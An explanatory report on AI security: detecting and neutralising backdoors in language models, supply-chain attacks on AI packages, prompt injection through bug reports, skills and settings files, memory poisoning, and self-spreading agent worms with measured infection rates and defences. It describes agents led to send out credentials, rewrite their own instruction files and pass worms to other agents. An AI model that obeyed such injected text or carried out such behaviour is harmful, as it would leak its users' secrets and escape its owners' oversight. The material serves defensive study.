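
The first sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. In a backdoored model, attention goes to the trigger tokens almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random because the trigger leads to one fixed response. The second sign is that backdoored models tend to have memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. If an auditor gives the model only the markers that normally open a chat message, it may output some of those examples, including the trigger. The third is that part of the trigger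 is often enough to set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can work, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

Microsoft's scanner collects the text that a model recites, picks out suspicious fragments and scores each one for the three signs. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Matsuoka reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

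Those are good figures for simple backdoors, but Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and has more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. A secret loyalty has no trigger phrase for the model to recite. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model recite its poisoned examples when its trigger was a topic. Only one of 512 samples was related to that topic. The paper's own method finds prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate it. For a copy of the deployment-tag model, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. An investigator would know where to look next, but would not yet have seen the model misbehave.

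Other researchers have looked for signs of the trigger in a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a fixed phrase, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Suppressing some features stopped the switch, but these were not necessarily the features that best revealed the trigger. The researchers already knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it, which an auditor usually can't do. Lamerton and Roger point to earlier work in which simple statistical tests on a model's activity caught sleeper agents, and suggest trying such tests on their own models.

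The US intelligence programme ran competitions between detection methods for several years. Reese and colleagues report that searching the weights for statistical oddities was fast and worked best on small models, but the traces became too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that would cause it, did better but took much more computing. Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

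They also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model acquires from data that nobody has tampered with. For example, a model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this as they would a planted trigger. Such a weakness is worth fixing, but detecting it doesn't show that anybody planted it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

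All these methods might fail against an attacker who knows enough cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

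Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier and *h̃* the backdoored one, each giving +1 for approval or −1 for refusal. With the key, the firm can turn an application *x* into a very similar *x*′ for which

*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* that the bank might run gives nearly the same results for both:

|Pr[*D*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]| is negligible.

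"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key's length grows.

Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions. In one, the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The firm adds a check to the classifier for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can easily verify. When the firm hides a valid signature in the small details of an application it has chosen, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants. To find even one application that reveals the backdoor, the bank would in effect have to forge a signature.

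The other construction remains undetectable even if the bank can read every weight and all the training data. The firm trains the classifier honestly but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers that training starts from. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require an efficient solution to a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard.

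Backdoors in language models may still be detectable, because the white-box proofs concern classifiers with a single hidden layer, drawn from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model's weights, so the proof has no exact standard of "clean" to use. Later researchers extended the result to language models with a technique that scrambles a program while keeping its function, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes that approach as far from practical. The same paper reports that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner less power than an outsider could get without the key.

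Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in some networks with many layers, and even unlimited computing power would barely help a test detect it. The network's first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, and the later layers must not enlarge or shrink differences too much. Whoever trains the network can then choose a secret change *z* that barely affects the output when added to an input *x*, however different *x* and *x* + *z* are. This could let a forged image pass as genuine. It would not make a coding agent send credentials to a stranger, and today's language models don't have this structure.

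For backdoors planted through poisoned data, there is now a result in the defender's favour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, starts from the fact that a poisoned model has to learn its trigger from examples. Suppose the attacker's training method turns a set of labelled examples into a model that misses a fraction *ε*₁ of triggers and misfires on a fraction *ε*₀ of ordinary inputs. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the backdoor responds to *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *T*(*x*) be the true trigger rule. Then

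Pr[*g*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*)] ≤ max(*ε*₀, *ε*₁).

The attacker's method of planting a rule is also a way of learning it. A defender with as many labelled examples can use the same method to recover the rule about as accurately, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker and the defender succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When learning the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

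The defender needs examples of the trigger, which a good attacker withholds. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate test attacks or by studying an attack that has already happened, so the result may be more useful after a disaster than before one. The result also covers only rules that reach the model through the labels on its examples. It does not cover an insider who writes directly to the weights or controls the random numbers, or an attacker who plants documents that state the rule in prose, as Hu and colleagues did.

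### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, borrow this comparison to explain how a user might disarm a backdoor that no test can detect. Suppose a program *P* adds whole numbers, with answers that wrap around like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user who needs *x* + *y* can pick a random number *u*, ask *P* for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the two results, because

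(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) = *x* + *y*.

Each of the three requests fails about 15 per cent of the time, so at least 55 per cent of attempts give the right answer. The user repeats the process with new values of *u* and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct. An attacker gains nothing by corrupting the sum of *x* and *y* in particular, because the user almost never asks for it directly.

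The trick works only when the answers to different questions are related in a simple way. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. No one has found a similar relation for writing software, where the right fix for one bug can't be assembled from the fixes for other bugs chosen at random.

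Goldwasser and colleagues had already considered simpler remedies in 2022. One is to add random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Another is a little extra training, but they showed that a backdoor based on signatures can survive that too.

### Keeping planted behaviour out

Since nobody can reliably find or remove a sophisticated backdoor, it is important to stop attackers from planting one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs, insider-threat programmes, data filters and records of where data came from. Ordinary software security adds other measures, each of which protects a different entry point.

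| Measure | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance and filtering | Untrusted sources and crude poison | Poison that looks harmless; trusted sources that an attacker has taken over |
| Review of training changes by two people | One insider or one stolen account | Collusion; changes too subtle for either reviewer |
| Tamper-evident logs | Secret changes to the record afterwards | The attack itself; actions that nobody logs |
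| Insider-threat programmes | Staff whom an attacker has recruited or placed | Poisoned public data; executives with power over the programme |
| Signed checkpoints | A swapped or altered file of weights | Anything in the weights before signing; a stolen signing key |
| Reproducible lineage | Undeclared data, code or edits to the weights | Poison in the declared data |

Filtering is the only one of these defences that deals directly with what strangers write on the public web. Lamerton and Roger asked a model to rate 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125 per cent, one of the three with the highest rating was, which they consider enough to start an investigation. But the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, unlike the bland answers in *Phantom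 Transfer* that got past every filter. A sample of 100 would also almost never include any of 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, so a developer would have to screen everything.

An imperfect filter can still help. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and a filter catches 90 per cent, the attacker has to plant 2,500, ten times as many. That may not deter an attacker who can post automatically. Spies who have studied the filter can avoid the extra work, as they do in a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028.

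Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who has handled it. Developers can use them to exclude doubtful sources and, if they later find poisoned data, to trace and delete related material. Even with these records, data from a reputable source can still be poisoned, because an attacker may have edited it shortly before the developer collected it.

Two-person review means that nobody can change the training data, code or settings alone. This would stop a lone engineer, or a hacker with one engineer's password, from secretly adding training examples. But the reviewers have to understand what they approve, which is difficult when the change is a file of 10,000 ordinary-looking answers. If AI systems both write and review changes, two copies of one compromised model could approve each other's work. The rule also won't work if executives can waive it.

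Tamper-evident logs usually rely on a hash, a short value that a program calculates from data. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The company should keep a copy of the latest hash where an intruder can't reach it, or the intruder could rebuild the whole chain. Logs make an attack harder to hide and help investigators work out which models it affected, but they don't prevent it. An insider-threat programme, which vets staff and watches for unusual access, makes someone responsible for reading the logs.

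A signed checkpoint also uses a hash. The developer calculates the hash of the weights and signs it with a secret key, so anyone who later loads the model can verify that the weights haven't changed. This detects when an intruder has swapped the file in storage or a stranger has passed off an altered copy as the original. Like any integrity check, it can't detect problems that were present before the developer signed the weights, including the effects of poisoned training data.

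Reproducible lineage covers more of the process. The developer records the data, code, settings and random numbers behind each checkpoint in enough detail for someone else to repeat the training and compare the results. Any hidden step would then show up as a difference. But repeating a large training run costs as much as the original, and small rounding differences between machines can add up until the weights no longer match exactly. Developers could instead repeat short, randomly chosen stretches of training, but they would miss some tampering.

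Records of this kind are also relevant to the undetectability theorem, because the hardest backdoor to detect in the 2022 paper depends on the trainer choosing the initial random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly, while the trainer proves that it followed the agreed procedure. This might prevent a backdoor that nobody could detect afterwards. They warn that it works only when the customer already knows how to train the model and is just renting computing power. Nearly all users of commercial models rely on the trainer's expertise, so it wouldn't help them.

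### Protection against tampering and against theft

Companies have clearer guidance on stopping thieves from copying a model's weights than on stopping saboteurs from changing them. In 2024, the think tank RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne consider theft only partly addressed because companies haven't fully implemented the framework. They found no equivalent framework that maps the threats from tampering, sets security levels or provides guidance for developers.

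Some protections, such as strict limits on who can reach the stored weights, hinder both theft and sabotage. A company can also make theft much harder by limiting how much data leaves its network, because the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. This doesn't stop a saboteur, who only has to get something small into the network. The 420,000 tokens of poison in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would fit in about two megabytes, and a developer that collects text from the public web may download them itself.

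Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market pressure alone will close the gap, and want the US government to pay for research and have NIST write voluntary standards. They also propose exercises in which intelligence agencies attack developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison leading models. Most detection results so far come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. In these exercises, the defenders would have to look for a backdoor without being told its trigger or whether one existed.

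## How does malicious code take over an AI system already in use?

Even if a developer trains a model carefully and delivers its signed weights intact, an attacker can still take over the agent that a customer builds around it. The agent runs on third-party software, follows instructions from settings files and stored notes, and reads messages from almost anyone. An attacker who tampers with any of these can redirect the agent without changing the weights.

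### Text that acts as a command

Malicious code for an AI agent can be a sentence in English as well as instructions for a computer to execute. An ordinary email program won't act on a message that asks it to forward every password, because it treats the message only as text to display. A model, however, receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a bug report as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions above anything in a bug report, but this priority is a learned tendency that the computer doesn't enforce.

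Prompt injection places an attacker's instructions in text that an AI agent reads. In an example from Microsoft (2026), the attacker puts an instruction in a bug report, inside a comment that web browsers don't display. An employee who opens the report sees nothing odd, but the agent reads the raw text, including the comment. Mondaq describes a variant called "agentjacking", in which attackers send a coding agent fake error reports through a service that its owner trusts, such as the crash-reporting tool Sentry. The agent treats the reports as genuine and runs the attacker's commands.

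How often agents obey depends on how hard the attacker tries. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute, then a part of NIST, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the best of the new attacks that testers wrote for this agent succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. The model dates from 2024, so these percentages say little about current agents. But a low score on a fixed set of attacks is weak reassurance for any agent, because a real attacker can adapt the wording and keep sending it. If an injection works once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent, a hundred emails give the attacker a

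1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

chance of at least one success.

### Theft or takeover?

In a takeover, the attacker changes what the AI agent does. Many attacks on AI products leave the AI's behaviour unchanged. The attacker hides ordinary malware in the software around a model and steals the passwords on the machine. As a rough test, an attack that would still work with the model switched off is not a takeover.

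Theft and takeover need different fixes. A stolen password is not in itself a loss of control over an AI system, but it can lead to one if it gives the thief access to the agent's settings or memory. An attacker who has taken over an agent can also use it to steal.

### Where an implant can sit

Matsuoka maps the places where someone can plant hidden behaviour in an agent. Six of them are open to attackers after a model's release.

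| Location | How the implant enters | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | The user downloads a file that runs code as it loads, or one with an altered prompt template | As long as the file; code that has already run may have installed itself elsewhere | Replacing the whole download, including templates and loading code; rebuilding the machine if code ran |
| Software package | An attacker publishes a bad version of a trusted package | Until someone removes its files | Rebuilding from a clean copy and replacing credentials |
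| Skill or plug-in | The user installs a lookalike, or an update turns a harmless one malicious | Until the user deletes the installed copy | Uninstalling it, rebuilding and replacing credentials |
| Start-up settings | An attacker changes a file that the agent or its tools load at the start of each session | Every session, including on other people's copies | Restoring the file from a copy that the agent can't edit |
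| Stored memory | The agent saves an attacker's text as a note or a lesson | As long as the store survives | Rebuilding the memory from entries whose source is known |
| Passing input | The agent reads an email, web page or bug report | Normally until the conversation ends | Clearing the conversation and quarantining the message |

Some model files use Python's Pickle format, which can contain instructions that the computer executes while loading the file. Malware can then run before the model processes any tokens. Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem. A less obvious method is to edit the prompt template, which comes with the model and arranges each conversation before the model reads it. An attacker who edits the template can add an instruction to every prompt. Checking the weights would not reveal the edit, because it leaves them unchanged.

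An attacker who only wants passwords may not need a real model. The security company Kaspersky found more than 15,000 different malicious programs posing as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini software in the first five months of 2026 (TechCentral, 2026).

### Poisoned packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). One package often depends on dozens of others, so a developer may install code from people they have never heard of. A supply-chain attack puts malware into a package that developers already trust.

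LiteLLM is a popular package that connects programs to many companies' AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The malware searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent what it found to an address made to look like one of LiteLLM's own. Developers could receive the malware automatically if they installed the latest version, or used another package that did. Users of LiteLLM's official ready-made image did not receive it, because the image specified exact versions.

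The attackers seem to have got in through a security tool. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain that the system that tests and publishes the company's software ran a scanner called Trivy without specifying a fixed version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read long-lived publishing passwords it did not need. The attackers then uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. They planted the malware deliberately, but the shared environment was a design fault, and each made the other more harmful.

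Eight months later, attackers did much the same to Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. They published a malicious version at 20:35 UTC on 17 November, and PyPI removed it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later, they uploaded another, which stayed up for about eight minutes. Both versions ran the malware whenever Python started, even in programs that never used the toolkit. They also loaded the last genuine version of the toolkit's core, so agents kept working normally.

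TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates about 150 downloads, based on an average of 287 an hour. That corresponds to only the first 31 minutes; the same rate over both periods gives about 190. The security researcher Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, gives a firmer figure, having confirmed that the address collecting the stolen data captured at most 50 deliveries. Even 50 could be serious, because each could contain working credentials for several services.

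Malware can do harm even when exposure is short. In 27 confirmed cases of credential-stealing malware, attackers logged in with the stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to a study by the software company Elastic reported in Help Net Security's *Week in review*.

Victims of the Agent Framework attack need to do more than change their passwords. Cloud services often let a build machine prove its identity and request a temporary token without a stored password, and the malware made such requests. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the security company StepSecurity warns that new passwords won't cancel tokens already issued, though it hasn't confirmed that any request succeeded. It advises victims to isolate the machine before running Python again, rebuild it from a clean copy and review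 which machines may request tokens.

Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got permission to publish. Read found no matching release in Microsoft's source code, which suggests that the attackers built the versions elsewhere and uploaded them directly. Microsoft has since said that the malware was in the published packages and not in the source code, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?* (2026). Inspecting only the public source code would therefore not have revealed it.

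The incidents involving LiteLLM and Agent Framework, both AI products, were thefts. The malware would have worked just as well in a package unrelated to AI, such as one for drawing charts. AI packages are attractive targets because the machines that run them often hold keys to models, code and cloud accounts.

### From one developer to many victims

Stolen credentials are especially dangerous when they include permission to publish. Suppose a developer maintains ten packages and installs an infected one. The malware finds the developer's publishing credential, looks up the ten packages and releases a new version of each containing a copy of itself. Other developers install those versions, and the malware repeats the process with their packages. A program that spreads like this is called a worm. It does not have to break into the registry, because it publishes each update with an authorised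 developer's credential.

In 2026 a group called TeamPCP, which TechCentral also blames for the LiteLLM attack, used a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. The worm first appeared in April, in packages related to the business software company SAP. On 11 May it reached TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building websites. The attackers tricked TanStack's own build system into publishing 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the attack also compromised the Python package of the French AI company Mistral.

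SC Media (2026) reports that the wave affected more than 170 packages, which together had over 518 million downloads. The download figure shows how popular the packages were, not how many people installed an infected version. Accounts from two victims give a better idea of the damage.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes malware that infected two employees' devices and copied a limited number of credentials from the code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them and required everyone with its Mac apps to update by 12 June. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or altered its software. The company had already begun to introduce a setting that delays the installation of newly published packages, but the two devices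 didn't have it yet.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, noticed the infection on 11 May and replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken, but missed one. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an intruder used that credential three days later to start copying all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom. Grafana refused to pay. Outside investigators found no tampering with the software Grafana delivers to users, but the review took weeks and covered 1,200 repositories.

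The stolen credentials led to further attacks. SANS Internet Storm Center cites reports that link credentials from the TanStack wave to an infected add-on for the code editor VS Code, which attackers published on 18 May. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), malware in a VS Code add-on gave attackers control of an account on GitHub, where many companies store their code, on 29 May. The account had access to Red Hat's code, and the attackers infected 32 of the company's packages with Miasma, a variant of the earlier worm. TeamPCP had by then released the earlier worm's code to the public. Red Hat found that none of its products contained the infected versions.

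Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 infected versions and found that they carried genuine signatures of origin, because the attackers controlled Red Hat's real build system and published the packages through it. Microsoft also found that Miasma left a decoy token for victims to discover. Cancelling tokens is normally one of the first things to do after a theft, but if someone cancelled this one, the malware could erase the user's home directory.

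Miasma hit Microsoft three days after the company published this analysis. On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories after someone added malware to one of them. StepSecurity (2026) traced the change to an account that attackers had used on 19 May to infect durabletask, a Microsoft Python package. Microsoft may not have replaced all the credentials after the May attack, the worm may have stolen new ones, or somebody else may have forged the account's name on the change. HaystackID cautions that nobody has shown all 73 repositories contained the malware. Microsoft restored them after a review.

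More worm attacks followed. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Miasma's operators updated more than 20 package versions in under three seconds on 24 June. Since 10 November, someone with stolen GitHub credentials has put a credential stealer into tens of thousands of repositories, and Help Net Security reports that it ran in more than 1,800 of them.

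### Settings that run at the start of every session

Most of this was theft, but the change to Microsoft's repository on 5 June added settings files for several coding tools. These files would start the malware when a developer opened the project, even if the developer installed no package.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the files for the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI used a legitimate feature that runs a chosen program at the start of each session. The file for VS Code similarly ran a program when a user opened the folder. None of these files relied on the model following an instruction. For Cursor, another coding agent, the attackers wrote an instruction telling the agent to run the malware as a required step in setting up the project. This is a prompt injection, which works only if the model follows the instruction. The takeover lasted for one command, and its purpose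 was theft.

A settings file is included in every copy of a project and takes effect each time someone opens the project. A developer who replaces every stolen password but keeps the infected folder may therefore lose the new passwords the next time they open the project. This is one possible explanation for the repeated attack on durabletask. Besides starting a program, a settings file can contain standing instructions for the agent, which an attacker can use to change how the agent handles every later task.

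### Skills that change after installation

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a particular job. Users download skills from public collections much as they download phone apps. A malicious skill is a convenient way to take over an agent because the agent is supposed to follow the skill's instructions.

Attackers published copies of existing skills on skills.sh, the cloud company Vercel's collection of skills for AI agents. They gave the copies similar names and left them harmless while people installed them. Later they added instructions for the agent to gather passwords, keys and database credentials and send them to the attackers with details of the machine. The security company Zenity Labs discovered the campaign, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these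 skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That total can count the same person many times and doesn't show how many installs received the malicious instructions. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but installed copies remain until users delete them.

Unlike the LiteLLM and Agent Framework thefts, this attack took over the agent's behaviour. The agent used its own access to the machine to find the secrets and send them out, which can look like an ordinary task to an outside observer. Matsuoka lists what such a theft needs: the agent must be able to reach a secret, the malicious instruction must take effect, the agent must have authority to act, and the data must have a route out of the network to someone who can receive it. The same skill would fail in an agent without access to secrets or the internet.

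Malicious skills are probably still a small share of the total. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. But a user's risk also depends on how widely the malicious skills are installed, and a single popular one can do more harm than many that few people use. A survey that checked the skills.sh copies before the attackers changed them would also have counted them as harmless.

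Sergey Lozhkin of Kaspersky told TechCentral that a skill can look entirely legitimate and fetch its real instructions from the internet when the agent uses it. The file on the user's machine never needs to change, and an antivirus scan finds nothing because the malicious part isn't there yet.

Plug-ins can change unnoticed as well. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, small programs that follow a common standard for connecting models to data and services. A researcher at the security company Corelight fixed one server to a single version and did not change its configuration for five weeks. Help Net Security reports that it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages during that time. Nobody had attacked it, but an attacker could have used any of those packages to get in.

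### Messages that become memories

Attackers can reach an agent most easily through the input it reads, but the effect is normally the shortest-lived. An instruction injected through an email disappears when the conversation ends unless the agent saves it, for example in a notes file that the harness loads into later conversations.

Matsuoka describes an attack in two stages. Let *m*₀ be the agent's memory at the start, *s* a message from the attacker and *r* the rule that the attacker wants to plant. When the agent reads *s*, it stores the rule:

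*m*₁ = Write(*m*₀, *r* | *s*).

Nothing harmful happens yet. Later, another message *t* arrives, and the agent searches its memory for anything relevant. Its next action depends on both the message and what it finds:

*a* = *π*(*t*, Retrieve(*m*₁, *t*)),

where *π* is the policy of the model and its harness.

In the earlier examples, *s* might be a bug report that leads the coding agent to note, as a lesson from experience, that it should skip the backup check whenever a release is urgent. Weeks later, *t* is a genuine request for an urgent release. Neither message looks very suspicious alone, and whoever reviews the second may never have seen the first. Replacing the model wouldn't help, since the new model would read the same notes. The company has to work out where each note came from and discard those it can't trust.

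An attacker can train a backdoor, a rule that makes an AI system misbehave under a certain condition, into a model's weights, but can also plant one without any training. AgentPoison, one of the experiments Matsuoka cites, put a backdoor into an agent's memory or reference documents and left the model unchanged. If several agents share a memory, one poisoned note can reach them all. In some experiments, injected text has also made agents pass it on to other agents.

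Attackers can also use stolen credentials to take the same route. Researchers at the security company Darktrace used stolen keys for Anthropic's Claude platform to control Claude Code remotely through the platform's memory feature and extract a one-gigabyte file, Help Net Security reports. This was a laboratory test, but attackers already have a supply of such keys. Miasma searched its victims' machines for Anthropic keys and checked whether they worked. A company that treats a stolen AI key only as a billing problem could leave an attacker in control of its agent.

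### An insider who edits the instructions

Some people can change an AI system's behaviour without malware, because their job gives them access to its instructions. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the standing instructions for Grok's replies at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed the company's normal review.

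The person took over the system's behaviour without stealing anything. Doing so required no knowledge of machine learning and no changes to weights or training data. One edit affected conversations all over the network at once. The edit was also crude, and users noticed within hours. xAI could undo it by restoring the earlier text. In Stix and colleagues' terms, this was a deviation, the mildest kind of loss of control.

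A subtler edit might have lasted much longer. An instruction to slightly favour one company's products, or to give certain users worse advice, would not have produced strange replies for people to share. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions for outsiders to examine, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for problems around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or why.

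## Could one compromise spread until people cannot regain control?

xAI could undo the change to Grok by restoring one piece of text. Recovery would be much harder if a malicious instruction copied itself between agents belonging to thousands of different owners, or if malware carried its own AI model from one machine to the next. Researchers have built both kinds of worm in laboratories. The package worms of 2026 needed no model, because they ran code that their authors had written in advance.

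### Worms made of text

The forerunner was Morris II, by Cohen and colleagues, which Matsuoka describes in detail. It attacked email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when they draft a reply. The malicious message's wording made the model treat it as instructions. It told the model to copy the whole message into the reply and to carry out a harmful task, such as adding private details from the user's other emails. The reply carried all of this to another person, whose assistant stored it and later did the same.

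The researchers used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one setup, about one in five emails written by an infected assistant infected another assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the message almost always copied itself and did its task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while success fell to 64 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the researchers had written the email program, and it retrieved and reused old messages automatically. In some versions, a person still had to send the draft.

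They also built a detector that flags outgoing emails suspiciously similar to incoming ones. It caught every malicious message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of ordinary ones. At that rate, a company that sends 40,000 emails a day would get 600 false alarms.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a product people use to run personal AI agents. It has more than 40,000 active copies. An OpenClaw agent can edit the file of standing instructions that it loads at the start of every session. The worm's message persuades the agent to add two instructions to this file. One makes the agent run the attacker's task at every start, and the other makes it pass the worm on whenever it talks to others in a shared channel.

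The researchers delivered the worm through a web page, a malicious skill or a direct message. They combined each route with three harmful tasks and five models, and ran every combination 50 times:

3 × 3 × 5 × 50 = 2,250 trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the worm changed the file, ran its task after a restart and passed itself on. This happened in 63 per cent of trials. The success rate ranged from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5. When the worm arrived as a skill, the rate across all models was 82 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised the rate from 54 to 78 per cent. In a separate test, the worm was still in the file after five restarts for all 90 infected agents.

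The worm spread less far through direct messages than through skills, because each agent reworded the message slightly and the instructions became vaguer. In tests that stopped after five agents, it reached an average of 3.0 agents by direct message and 4.8 by skill.

Laboratory conditions made the attack easier. The agents ran with default settings in quiet channels, with nobody present who might have noticed one agent asking another to rewrite its instructions. The researchers also prepared the malicious skills in advance. They expect a real outbreak to move more slowly and fail more often at each step.

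### Warnings, blocked commands and sandboxes

Zhang and colleagues then tested defences on four of the models, which had an average infection rate of 65 per cent without protection. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55 per cent. In the strictest warning, they told the agent never to change its own files because of a message, web page or skill, but the worm still succeeded 37 per cent of the time. The agent reads the warning and the worm's instructions in the same file, and often follows whichever is more specific about what to do next.

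Controls outside the model worked better, but only one of them stopped the worm from spreading.

| What the worm did | No control | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the agent's instructions | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Ran its harmful task | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed itself on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting which commands an agent may run stopped the harmful task, but the agent kept infecting others because it edits files through a separate function that the restriction doesn't cover. An owner who saw only the blocked commands might conclude that the attack had failed. The harmful task would run if somebody loosened the restriction, and the attacker could also switch to a task that needed no forbidden command.

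The sandbox runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changes when the session ends, so the worm's instructions never reach the real file. This design explains the zero result regardless of how well the model resists persuasion, as long as the worm can't break out of the container. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on, but most were templates or backups, so they are weak evidence about the 40,000 active copies.

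Other agent products share OpenClaw's weakness. An adapted version of the worm succeeded 57 per cent of the time on Hermes Agent, which scans skills for suspicious code. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report a worm that passed through three agent products in three steps without anyone adapting it to each. They have withheld most of their measurements while the developers fix the flaws, so it is hard to judge how reliably this worm spreads.

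Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far their worm might go. Let *k* be the number of agents that each infected agent contacts in a round, *p* the chance of infecting each one, and *c* the share of infected agents that owners clean up per round. In their model, the infected share of the population settles at

1 + ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 + *kp*).

They assumed five contacts. With the most resistant model (*p* = 0.40), and with owners cleaning half of all infected agents every round, this gives

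1 + ln(0.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 37 per cent.

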